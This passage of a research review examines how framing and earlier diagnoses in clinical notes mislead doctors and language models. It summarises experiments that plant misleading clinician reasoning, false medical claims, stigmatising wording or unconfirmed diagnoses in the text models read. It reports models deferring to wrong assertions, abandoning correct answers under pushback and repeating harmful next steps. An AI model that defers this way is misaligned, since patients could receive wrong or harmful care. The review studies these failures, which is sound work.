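A note can influence treatment without suggesting any diagnosis. In a randomised experiment at a large US academic medical centre, 413 medical students and residents read one of two notes about a hypothetical 28-year-old man with severe pain from sickle cell disease. Both notes contained the same medical facts, but only one used neutral language. The other cast doubt on the man's pain by stating that he insisted it was "still a 10". It also described him as refusing his oxygen mask rather than not tolerating it, and included irrelevant details, such as that he had been with friends outside a McDonald's. The researchers had taken this language from real records.

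Readers of the stigmatising note had a less positive attitude to the patient, scoring 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, against 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. The residents among them also chose weaker pain treatment, averaging 4.7 on a scale from 2 to 7, against 5.3. The note evidently had these effects even though many readers could see that it was unfair. Only 45% thought that its author had a neutral or positive attitude to the patient, compared with 88% for the neutral note. When asked which features conveyed an attitude, readers picked out nearly all of the roughly 20 differences between the notes.

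Because the medical facts were the same, the experiment is good evidence that framing changed the residents' treatment choices. But a single note contained many slights, so an ordinary note with one or two would probably have less effect. The experiment also can't show which phrases mattered most.

Monick and Zhang tested a subtler difference in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, the small framing experiment mentioned earlier. They slightly adapted a pulmonary embolism case from an earlier New Zealand study for American doctors. The case had two versions with the same clinical facts. One opened with the classic clues in textbook terms, such as "hemoptysis" and "tachycardia", while the other scattered them through the text in plainer words, such as "blood-tinged sputum" and "heart rate of 110 bpm". Thirty-nine emergency physicians each read one version,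 some with only 62 seconds to do so, and gave their three most likely diagnoses.

Physicians who read the textbook version were more likely to name embolism. Among the 32 who named it, the odds of putting it first were 13.6 times higher with that version, but with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 86. Time pressure did not clearly change whether physicians named embolism, but those who named it were more likely to put it first when they were short of time. Monick and Zhang wanted to know whether time pressure strengthens the effect of framing, but their sample was too small to tell. A second case, about a lung disease that only 9% of the physicians recognised, yielded no usable comparison.

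In this experiment the frame pointed towards the diagnosis the case was written to suggest, so it helped the physicians who read it. Similar framing could presumably mislead physicians if a note's author had the wrong disease in mind.

### Remedies tested on people

Ly and colleagues suggest giving doctors a patient's symptoms rather than a diagnosis, but they did not test this. The closest tests are the groups in the other experiments that received no diagnosis. In Meyer's simulation, students' accuracy was 92% with no diagnosis, 94% with a correct one and 27% with a wrong one. But the case was easy, and a correct diagnosis could hardly help when nearly all the students succeeded without it. In Staal's harder cases, interns given only a complaint scored 0.11 lower than with the correct diagnosis, which may be due to chance, but they thought of more alternatives. Whether to withhold a diagnosis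 therefore depends on how hard the case is and how often the referring doctor is right.

Asking people to try harder has a poor record of reducing bias. The Iowa researchers told some physicians that they would have to account for their judgements, but the irrelevant number influenced them as much as it did the others. Cognitive forcing, which teaches clinicians to stop and check their thinking for known biases, has strong theoretical support, but Monick and Zhang cite two trials in which it did not reduce diagnostic errors. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, argues that willpower and awareness do not prevent bias in forensic work either, and that deliberately trying to suppress it can make it stronger. This is consistent with the behaviour of the specialists who wrongly believed that earlier diagnoses did not influence them.

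Deliberate reflection is a more specific task in which clinicians list several possible diagnoses and, for each, the findings that make it more or less likely. Monick and Zhang consider guided reflection the most promising remedy so far, although they describe the evidence for reducing errors as weak overall. Staal and colleagues asked for alternative diagnoses only after the interns had finished all six cases, in case the question prompted reflection and weakened the influence of the suggestions. Reflection would address the problem in Meyer's simulation, where students rarely asked the questions that could have helped them tell a heart attack from a clot.

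Another remedy is to hide the earlier opinion. Elmore's trial compared specialists who saw an earlier diagnosis with specialists who did not, and Elmore and colleagues recommend hiding first opinions when the aim is an independent second one. If the second specialist agrees without having seen the first opinion, the agreement is new evidence, which a copied diagnosis is not. Most of the specialists in the trial, however, preferred to see first opinions.

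Forensic scientists have turned this idea into a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which an examiner receives information. A fingerprint examiner studies and documents the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's. An expanded version covers other kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that examiners in this version receive only information relevant to their task. They start with the evidence itself, such as the body for a forensic pathologist, and receive the rest in an order that depends on how biasing, objective and relevant it is.

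The documentation matters because examiners can abandon a judgement they have already made. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had previously judged. Some believed that the suspect had confessed, others that he had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements. The experiment shows the danger that sequential unmasking is meant to prevent, but it doesn't measure how many errors the procedure prevents in practice.

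*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes an analysis in which Bill Thompson modelled forensic examiners who require less similarity to declare a match because of irrelevant information. He found that this can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. Critics of hiding information argue that context makes decisions more accurate, but his analysis challenges this for forensic laboratories. A confession can also be double counted if an examiner who knows about it becomes readier to declare a match, because the jury then hears it from the police and, in effect, again from the laboratory. Dror warns more generally that the parts of a legal case can bias one another while appearing to give independent support.

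The critics' point is stronger in medicine, where much of the context is relevant. An emergency doctor can't safely wait to learn about a penicillin allergy, and a history of heart failure bears on why a patient is breathless. With sequential unmasking, the doctor would see such information after recording a first impression from the symptoms and examination. None of these medical experiments tested that sequence. Elmore's specialists had judged each slide before they saw another doctor's opinion of it, but they had done so a year earlier.

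## Experiments that place a judgement in a text a model reads

A language model starts each new run with only its context, whereas Elmore's specialists may have remembered some of their slides from a year earlier. A researcher can therefore test a single model on the same text with and without an added judgement, repeat each version twenty times, and attribute any consistent difference to the judgement. Most of these experiments use medical cases with known right answers.

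### A clinician's list without the right diagnosis

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, took 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and cut each one off before the doctors began to discuss it. They asked each model for a ranked list of three to seven possible diagnoses and a list of next steps, such as tests to order. In some runs the model received only the case. In others it also received one of two versions of a clinician's reasoning:

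- The expert version listed possible diagnoses, including the right one, and appropriate next steps.
- The misleading version had the same list with the right diagnosis deleted, and its next steps were ones that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

Lopez and colleagues tested eight models, most at several levels of reasoning (the steps a model writes out before it answers), for a total of 21 configurations. The prompt told the model to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

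With the misleading version, the models listed the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations and ranged from nothing measurable for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o. This is a milder test than the "PE" entry, because the clinician only left out the right diagnosis and nobody asserted a wrong one, so a model could include the right one without contradicting anyone.

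The clinician also had no findings that the model lacked. A weak model might still benefit from deferring to a better diagnostician, but the prompt asked for the model's own analysis, and a diagnosis's absence from the clinician's list is little evidence against it. Some of the loss could come from the limit on list length, since a model that adds the clinician's suggestions to a list of seven has to drop other diagnoses. That limit doesn't explain why 13 of the configurations also put the right diagnosis first less often.

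More reasoning reduced the loss in some model families but not in others:

| Model | Loss without reasoning (points) | Loss with reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.4 | 1.7 to 4.4 at the higher settings |
| Qwen3-80B | 11.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 to 4.9, with no clear trend |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not tested | 0.7 at the low setting, none at the high one |

Reasoning also raised GPT-5's score on the cases from 75.5% to 82.5% when it worked alone, and a model with a firmer answer of its own may be less influenced by the clinician's. Claude's and Gemini's scores fell little at any setting, so reasoning could not have reduced their losses by much.

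### Copying the expert, copying the mistakes

Expert reasoning raised inclusion of the right diagnosis in every configuration, by 20.4 points on average. Part of that gain came from models repeating the expert's list, which contained the answer. A model that copied the entire list would score 100% without reading the case. The share of runs that had at least three diagnoses in common with the expert rose from 65.8% before the models saw the expert's reasoning to 93.5% afterwards. The Qwen3 model without reasoning had both the largest gain in inclusion (44.2 points) and the largest rise in overlap with the expert's list, while Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest of each.

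Copying probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because all 21 configurations also ranked the right diagnosis first more often, which required choosing among the clinician's suggestions. But choosing from a short list that contains the answer is much easier than thinking of the answer, and Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two.

The misleading version's next steps allow a clearer test, because a model gains nothing by repeating them. Clinicians rated 246 of these steps by the harm they could do to the patient. Averaged over the 21 configurations, the models repeated them this often:

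| Possible harm | Steps repeated in at least 1 of 20 runs | Steps repeated in more than half the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The first column overstates the problem for a doctor who asks once, because it counts a potentially fatal step even if the model repeated it in only one of twenty runs. But some models failed consistently. GPT-4o repeated 29.6% of these steps in more than half of its runs, whereas ten configurations repeated none of them that often.

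Some of the repeated steps did not come from the clinician. At its high setting, Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but its overlap with the clinician's harmful steps was at most 0.51 points higher than when it worked alone, so it would have recommended most of them anyway. GPT-4o's overlap rose by 34.2 points. The rise in overlap, like a propagation rate, measures the clinician's influence better than the share of steps repeated.

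In a further experiment, the clinician argued with the model after it had chosen a diagnosis. When GPT-4o was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, it switched 97% of the time. When it was wrong and the clinician argued for the right one, it always switched. GPT-5 with reasoning gave up a right answer only 6% to 7% of the time, but it accepted a correction only about 27% of the time. A low rate of switching therefore does not by itself show good judgement, because a model that rarely switches may also keep its wrong answers.

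When the clinician gave reasons for the wrong diagnosis instead of only naming it, GPT-5 abandoned right answers more often and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less often. Without reasoning enabled, GPT-5 abandoned a right answer in 45.7% of cases when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when the clinician gave none. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an argument when it is given one and otherwise treat the assertion as an authoritative judgement, but they did not test this.

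### A bare assertion against a made-up fact

An earlier conclusion often reaches its reader without the reasoning behind it. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared such unsupported assertions with false evidence, citing copied diagnostic errors in patient records as one reason to study the problem. They used 8,627 multiple-choice questions from MedMisBench, which pairs each question with a false medical claim supporting a particular wrong option. For each question, they also wrote a sentence that pointed to the same wrong option without giving a reason. They gave a model the question alone, with the false claim, or with the unsupported assertion.

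| Model | Chose the wrong option after false evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

All three models followed the assertion more often than the evidence. This may be because a model can check a false medical claim against its medical knowledge, but can check "the answer is B" only against its own answer.

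How much weight the assertion should have had is harder to determine. A sentence that names the answer to an exam question usually comes from an answer key, which is usually right, and the models had no information about how often such sentences were wrong. Their responses also varied with the assertion's source. With GPT-5.4, the assertion raised the choice of the wrong option by 71 points when it came from an authority, 53 when it had no stated source and only 4 when it came from the patient. Discounting a patient's guess about an exam answer is sensible, but in the other two cases GPT-5.4 often followed the assertion on questions it could answer correctly by itself.

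Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), who built the collection, found similar differences between sources in *MedMisBench*. They tested 11 model configurations, whose average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when a question came with one false claim. Of the answers that had been right, 51.5% became wrong, mostly by changing to the option the claim supported. Claims from an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, overturned 69.5% of right answers, compared with 18.5% for claims from a patient.

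A panel of clinicians, medical students and clinical researchers checked a sample of the questions and judged that the original answer was still correct in 84.3% of them. In the rest, changing the answer may have been reasonable, so the true error rate is probably somewhat lower than the reported one.

The damage depended on the false claim being the only one. When the models saw a claim for every option, including a true one for the right answer, their average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no claims. A patient's record is more like the single-claim condition, because it tends to contain the diagnosis the doctors settled on and not a matching argument for each alternative.

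These results differ from those of Lopez and colleagues, especially for Google's models. In Lopez's test, Gemini 3 Pro ignored the misleading clinician almost completely. In Zhou's, its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, switched away from 61.7% of its correct answers with low reasoning effort and 65.0% with high. The difference may come from the tasks, which were very different. Lopez's models could list up to seven diagnoses, worked from a detailed case, and were told to think independently. Zhou's models had to choose one option when shown a sentence that presented a falsehood as medical fact. Extra reasoning helped GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly in Zhou's test, so its effect seems to depend on both the model and the kind of misleading text.

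### The same patient in a hostile note

Doctors can also pass on a judgement through their choice of words. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, wrote notes about four patients, one with sickle cell disease, one with obesity and knee pain, one with cirrhosis, and one with suspected fibromyalgia. The sickle cell note closely resembles the one that made residents choose weaker pain treatment. For each neutral note, Huang and colleagues wrote up to 21 stigmatising substitutions, seven for each of three kinds of language, and kept the vital signs and laboratory results the same.

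| Kind of language | Neutral note | Stigmatising note |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" | "poor effort with range of motion testing" |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
| Maligning | "based on his own research, he believes he may have fibromyalgia" | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" |

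Each model then chose one of four treatments. For the patient with knee pain, the options were to continue the current plan (scored 0), order an MRI scan (50), refer him to an orthopaedic surgeon (50), or order the scan and refer him (100). For example, a model that ordered only the scan in every version of the neutral note would average 50. If the stigmatising note led it to continue the current plan in half the versions, its average would fall to 25.

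All nine models chose less intensive treatment after reading the stigmatising notes. A single stigmatising sentence produced a statistically significant shift, and adding more sentences increased it. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 changed their treatment choices most and GLM 5.0 least, and some models hardly changed them for some conditions. Language that expressed doubt had the strongest effect on treatment. The notes influenced the models' choices most for fibromyalgia, which has no objective test, and least for sickle cell disease. Huang and colleagues also varied the patient's name, age, gender and race, but the wording of the note affected treatment far more than any of these.

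The result is good evidence that wording influences models, and the dose response makes it unlikely that one odd phrase caused the effect. Framing may not explain all of the influence, though, because the paired phrases also differ in content. "Sometimes" and "frequently" describe different amounts of oxycodone use. "Poor effort" suggests that the examination was unreliable, while "limited by discomfort" suggests a painful joint. A careful doctor might treat the two patients somewhat differently, even after discounting the tone of the notes.

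The scoring doesn't establish that the models' choices became worse, either. It gives the most points for providing the most care, and often for doing what the patient asked, but a doctor could reasonably refuse both a scan and a surgical referral for a knee with no significant swelling. Huang and colleagues also used only four notes, making 128 versions of each by changing the patient's personal details. The results show that a model reacts consistently to a particular note but reveal little about how it would react to others.

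The models also rated their attitude to each patient on a questionnaire, and the ratings fell for every model and every condition. This is weaker evidence of bias, because one item asks how likely the patient is to abuse drugs, and the stigmatising sickle cell note describes him as "narcotic dependent". A higher rating on that item could simply reflect an accurate reading of the note.

Changes in style may matter less when they don't carry a judgement about the patient. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) compared Gemini 4 Carbon's diagnoses for 400 cases in two registers, or styles of language. The wording of the main diagnosis changed in only 22 cases, and only in detail, such as whether it specified that coronary disease affected a single vessel. However, *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) found that models became less accurate when patients described the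 same illness in their own words.

### When models change a wrong answer

A reader who forms a wrong impression early can still drop it later. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* with MINT, a benchmark of 1,035 cases. They split each case into pieces and gave them to 11 models one at a time. In the main version, each model saw the question and answer options at the start and was told to wait until it had enough information before answering. It could answer at any point and change its answer afterwards.

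The models gave more than 55% of their first answers within the first two turns. Med42-70B, a model trained for medicine, gave an answer in 99.9% of the cases when it had seen only the question and options, before it had any information about the patient.

Fang and colleagues report that commercial models also corrected themselves, changing wrong answers to right ones up to 10.6 times as often as right ones to wrong. The ratio varies widely between models and sets of questions, partly because changes from right to wrong were so rare. On 600 cases from medical exams, GPT-5-mini corrected a wrong first answer in 20.0% of cases and replaced a right one with a wrong one in 1.7%. The small model Qwen2.5-3B introduced more errors than it fixed, correcting answers in 9.6% of cases and making right answers wrong in 16.0%.

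A high ratio alone does not show that a model was unaffected by its first answer. Each new piece of the case was real evidence, so most changes should have been improvements, and a model could correct several mistakes while keeping many others. In a second version of the test, the models received the same pieces in the same order but saw the question only at the end, so they had no early answer to anchor on. The table compares the two versions on the exam cases, for the six models that gave a final answer at least 98% of the time.

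| Model | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Correct when the question came last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Med42-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| Med42-8B | 38.7% | 48.9% | 62.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 31.1% | 29.4% | 39.0% |

GPT-5-mini's early mistakes had almost no effect on its final results. Med42-70B recovered from many of its early mistakes but finished 10.7 points lower than when it had to wait for the question. The stronger general models in this group could evidently abandon a first answer, but first answers seem to have held back the medical models and the weakest general model.

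MINT makes correction relatively easy because the right answer is always among the options and the evidence keeps coming. In less structured settings, models sometimes miss the significance of what they read. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, a 2026 study, describes a model that assumed a patient had HIV because his history listed two anti-infective drugs, then settled on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV. The patient was HIV-negative and was taking the drugs to prevent infection after a transplant. The more likely diagnosis was that his lymphoma had returned. In another case, a model kept its diagnosis of infection through all three rounds of information and never identified the patient's relapsed bone marrow disease. These individual examples don't show how often such failures happen.

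A model that can correct itself can also be persuaded to abandon a right answer. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the MINT cases again, but without answer options. Seven models each gave a diagnosis after receiving all the evidence. Each then received a wrong diagnosis, either from experienced clinicians or from neighbours with no medical training, and had to reconsider without any new findings.

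After the clinicians' advice, GPT-5-mini replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one in 11.2% of all cases, compared with 1.4% after the neighbours' advice. For MedGemma-27B, another medical model, the figures were 30.9% and 1.2%. When these two models changed to a wrong diagnosis after the clinicians' advice, it was nearly always the one the clinicians had suggested. The two prompts differed in more than the source, so the researchers ran a further test with GPT-5-mini that changed only the description of who was speaking. Its final accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with neighbours, a clear gap but smaller than with the original prompts.

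It is reasonable for a model to give more weight to clinicians than to neighbours. It may even be reasonable for it to defer to clinicians, since without answer options the seven models were right only 57% of the time on average, and experienced doctors might well do better. Deferring becomes dangerous when the doctors are wrong and the model has enough evidence to show it. Repetition may increase the pressure to defer, as *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) reports that models lost conviction in their first position as a user kept raising alternatives.

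### From a live opinion to an old note

The clinicians in these conversations are colleagues who offer a current opinion and ask the model to respond. Training chatbots to be helpful to users has a known side effect called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. A diagnosis in a three-year-old note doesn't come from the user, so models might resist it more easily, or they might resist it less because it reads as part of the patient's history rather than as a view open to challenge. MedMisBench included discharge notes among its authorities but grouped them with guidelines and official procedures, so its result for authorities doesn't show which is right. None of these experiments tested this directly by putting the same wrong diagnosis in the user's message in one version and in an old note in the other.

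The models' settings and age also limit how far the results apply to current systems. Huang and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum, and when they raised it for the most affected models, the shift shrank but did not disappear. *ROUNDS* ran GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning. GPT-4o, which did so badly with the misleading clinician, was among the oldest models in that experiment, and developers have since replaced most of the others too. Newer models can still be swayed, as GPT-5.4's deference to bare assertions shows, but the largest effects in these studies are probably larger than a current model would show with time to reason.

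The texts also differ in length. Each of Huang's notes fits on a page, and an exam question is often a single paragraph, but the Oregon residents wrote several pages per patient every day. The other details in a long record could hide a wrong diagnosis, but they could also hide the evidence against it.

The nearest test in full hospital records is *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026), which added an unsupported diagnosis to real patients' notes as an open possibility and asked models to summarise the hospital stay. The main model included the added diagnosis in 24.6% of its summaries when that diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. The model almost always kept the hedge, so "possible" remained "possible", whereas "provisional" disappeared from the vasculitis patient's chart. When a note states a wrong diagnosis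 as fact, as with the "PE" in Hirschtick's case, there is no hedge for a summary to keep.

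## Experiments in which models reread text written by models

Many hospitals now use AI scribes, programs that draft a clinical note from the consultation for the doctor to sign. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that staff can copy the signed note, summarise it and feed it to other AI tools, so a small mistake in the draft can grow as it moves through the record. They argue for measuring safety after the doctor signs the note, not only in the draft.

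Liu and colleagues, whose summaries of hospital stays appeared in the last section, designed their experiment around this loop. They took 300 admissions, one per patient, from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records that predates AI documentation. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote text into the records. Seven reader models, including Qwen, then received all the notes from before discharge and wrote the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that explains what happened during the stay. The team could compare each model's version with the one written by the patient's own doctor.

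### AI summaries added to the record

The team first tested whether AI summaries make a record harder for the next model to use. Qwen wrote summaries of the notes so far, each about 200 words long, and the team inserted them between the real notes until the summaries made up a chosen share of the record, from 5% to 50%. With 6,000 words of real notes, a 25% share means 2,000 added words, or ten summaries.

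Longer records might be harder to summarise whatever the added text contains, so the team made other versions of each record with the same amount of extra text in the same places. The extra text was either assessments and plans copied from earlier human notes, random copied passages, or boilerplate with no facts about the patient.

The table shows what changed for the main reader, Gemma-4-26B, when the extra text was AI summaries instead of copied plans.

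| Measure | 10% of record | 25% of record | 50% of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the doctor's wording (points) | −0.35 | −0.66 | −0.93 |
| Number of claims | +2.0 | +4.1 | +5.4 |
| Share of claims the doctor's version supports (points) | −1.2 | −3.7 | −3.5 |
| Share of claims it contradicts (points) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Accuracy as rated by a model (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.11 | −0.11 | −0.37 |

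The loss of overlap was about half as large as the ordinary variation between runs of the same model. But it appeared in all seven readers, ranging from 0.66 to 1.13 points when AI summaries made up a quarter of the record.

Most of the unsupported claims were things the doctor's version didn't mention, not contradictions of it, and some may have been true details that the doctor considered too minor to include. The test is therefore better evidence that AI summaries lead the next model to write longer, less selective accounts than that they lead it to write falsehoods. Contradictions and rated accuracy got clearly worse only at the 50% share, and few records are likely to contain that much AI text yet.

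To test whether the harm came from the content of the AI summaries or from their wording, the team had Qwen rewrite the copied plans in its own words, keeping every finding and how certain it was. The content was the cause, because rewriting changed the overlap score by at most 0.07 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the AI summaries still scored 0.28, 0.59 and 0.92 points below the rewritten plans at the three shares. It also mattered little whether a model was reading its own work, since Qwen's summaries lowered Qwen's overlap score about as much as they lowered Gemma's.

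The test does not identify what in the content was responsible. Qwen was told to state the patient's main problems and then add supporting findings, so it may have mentioned the same details repeatedly. A reader model could have taken the repetition as a sign that those details belonged in the final account.

### An unconfirmed diagnosis in one passage

The second test is closer to a copied misdiagnosis. Liu and colleagues call the error "diagnostic overcall", meaning that an AI system documents a possible diagnosis the record doesn't support. In their example, a doctor writes that a cancer is unlikely to have returned, and mentions it only because the patient keeps asking. A model could read the note as a sign that the doctors are seriously considering a recurrence.

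For each patient, the team chose one passage from the notes and a diagnosis that their search had not found in the record. Qwen rephrased the passage without changing its meaning to make the control record, then added the diagnosis to the rephrased passage as an open possibility to make the second record. The two records were otherwise identical, and both used Qwen's wording, so AI style could not explain any difference in results. A diagnosis counted as "related" if it was at least twice as common among patients with the same main illness as in the database overall, and as "unrelated" if it was less than half as common among them as in the database overall.

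A reader model summarised both records, and another model checked whether each summary called the diagnosis confirmed, called it possible or left it out. The propagation rate is

propagation rate = (1/n) × Σ m(planted) × [1 − m(control)]

Here n is the number of patients, and the sum runs over all of them. For each patient, m(planted) is 1 if the summary of the planted record mentions the diagnosis, as possible or confirmed, and 0 if it does not. The control record has the same kind of score, m(control). The product is 1 only when the diagnosis appears in the summary of the planted record and not in the other. Here is the calculation for five invented patients:

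| Patient | m(planted) | m(control) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 × (1 − 0) = 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 × (1 − 0) = 0 |

The products add up to 2, so the propagation rate is 2/5, or 40%. Counting only the mentions in the planted summaries would give 3/5, or 60%, because it would include patient C, whose symptoms led the model to mention the diagnosis even without the planting. The formula still counts a diagnosis that appears by chance in only the planted summary, but this should be rare for a condition that appears nowhere else in the record.

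The team scored six of the seven readers. They left out Qwen because it was also doing the checking.

| Reader | Related diagnoses | Unrelated diagnoses | Rated accuracy on the original records (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 31.2% | 23.9% | 2.72 |
| Gemma-4-26B (main reader) | 24.6% | 16.1% | 2.66 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.2% | 6.5% | 2.48 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.2% | 6.0% | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9.7% | 7.3% | 2.28 |
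| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.8% | 2.5% | 1.92 |

Both of the main reader's rates were clearly above zero, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. A second checking model, GPT-OSS-120B, produced nearly the same figures.

The two most accurate readers passed on the most planted diagnoses, and the least accurate reader passed on the fewest. A low rate is therefore not necessarily a good sign, because a model that misses much of a record will miss some planted diagnoses too. The readers also had little reason to leave these diagnoses out, since each one looked like a question a doctor had left open, and the prompt limited them to what was in the notes. The error was made earlier, when the diagnosis entered the record, and a careful human summariser might well have passed it on too.

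The models that read the notes turned a planted possibility into a confirmed diagnosis in at most 0.6% of the pairs. The prompt explicitly told them to hedge a finding the same way the notes did, so the result doesn't show whether they would keep a hedge without that instruction.

The main reader passed on diagnoses less often when a different model, Nemotron, wrote the additions (10.2% of related and 8.3% of unrelated diagnoses). Nemotron typically added five or six words, compared with sixteen for Qwen. This difference in length may explain the gap, because among additions of seven to twelve words, the two writers' diagnoses were passed on about equally often (13.5% and 14.3%), although these groups were small.

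Standard measures of summary quality didn't detect the planted diagnoses. Of 70 comparisons between planted and control summaries, two showed a statistically significant difference, fewer than the three or four expected by chance. A hospital that monitored only the average quality of its AI summaries would be unlikely to notice the problem.

A doctor on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the record with the planted diagnosis. He agreed with the checking model about propagation in 22 pairs, but judged only 14 of the 24 planted diagnoses to be real errors. Most of the others were reasonable possibilities given the rest of the record. The team had chosen targets using billing codes, and its search could miss a condition that the notes described under another name.

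The 24.6% is therefore the rate at which added diagnoses spread, and the rate for wrong diagnoses could be different. Of the ten diagnoses that the doctor agreed had spread, seven were errors, and he thought five of those were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. One doctor reviewing 24 pairs can't give a precise estimate, but his judgement shows that a hedged diagnosis can still be harmful.

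### From one round to many

In both tests, model-written text passed to another model only once. Qwen summarized the original notes, never its own earlier summaries, and no reader's output went back into the record. The vasculitis patient's diagnosis, by contrast, lost the word "provisional" over months of notes.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) measured this kind of loss in agent memory instead of medical records. Models extracted memories from long conversations, then repeatedly rewrote and merged them. Liu and Zhao counted how often an event's status changed, for instance from planned to completed, and how often its timing changed.

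| Type of change | Model | At first extraction | By round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of an event | Gemma-4-31B | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Status of an event | Qwen3-30B | 12.0% | 92.6% |
| Timing of an event | Gemma-4-31B | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Timing of an event | Qwen3-30B | 7.0% | 91.1% |

In one of the conversations, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and separately described her friends as supportive. According to the stored memory, she was building the academy with their support. Each part had some basis in the conversation, but the combination wrongly implied that the project had begun.

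The increase over four rounds can't be attributed to rewriting alone, because the writing settings and the set of memories also changed between rounds. Those changes don't affect the rates at first extraction, which are already much higher than the 0.6% in the hospital test, where Gemma-4-31B was one of the readers. The gap is hard to interpret because the two studies count different things, but the explicit instruction to preserve hedges may explain some of it.

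*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) found that results from short tests are poor predictors of results from long ones. The researchers gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields and asked for edits that the model then had to reverse. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files again. A model that made no mistakes would end up with exactly the original document. Each edit took place in a new session where the model had only the latest version to work from, so any mistake became part of the next session's starting text.

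After 20 edits, the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4, had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same share of the content intact after two edits (91.5% and 91.1%), but 48.3% and 64.1% after 20, so their early scores did not predict the later gap between them. Assuming a constant rate of loss would also have given a wrong prediction for Kimi K2.5. It lost 8.9% in its first two edits, and losing the same proportion in every later pair would have left only 39% after 20.

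Laban and colleagues measured damage to documents in general, not whether wrong conclusions survived. Still, if two models that match after one round can differ by 16 points after ten, the hospital test's single round is weak evidence about a record that models summarise every day for weeks. None of these experiments involved many rounds of rewriting real patient records, which would be the closest equivalent to copy-forward. Liu and colleagues list repeated rounds as a next step, as well as testing the leading commercial models, which they left out.

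### Memory that an agent rewrites at every step

Some agents already work in a loop like this, keeping a short summary of their progress and rewriting it after every action. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, describe the update with a simple rule:

new memory = f(task, previous memory, last action, current observation)

Here f is the language model that writes the memory. Anything that happened more than one step ago can reach the new memory only through the previous one. If the agent filled a kettle ten steps ago, the memory still includes this only because nine rewrites in a row kept it. A false claim can survive in the same way. Like a line copied in a medical chart, it gains no support from being repeated.

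Choi and colleagues traced two false claims through one run of an agent in a simulated environment. According to its memory, the agent was in the bathroom and a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The model corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot, although the same short text contradicted both.

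Over the following steps, the agent stayed in the kitchen and the pot stayed empty. The false claim about the pot survived several more rewrites despite repeated observations of the empty pot. The claim then became too vague to call true or false and finally disappeared, but the model never wrote that the pot was empty. The model also got the location wrong again after having corrected it.

This goes beyond the hospital tests, in which nothing in the record contradicted the planted diagnosis. But Choi and colleagues picked this run after seeing the results, so it shows only that such errors can happen. The agent also used a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and a stronger one might have noticed the empty pot. The team compared several ways of training the memory writer, some of which improved the agent's task performance, but didn't measure whether any of the methods made false claims less persistent.

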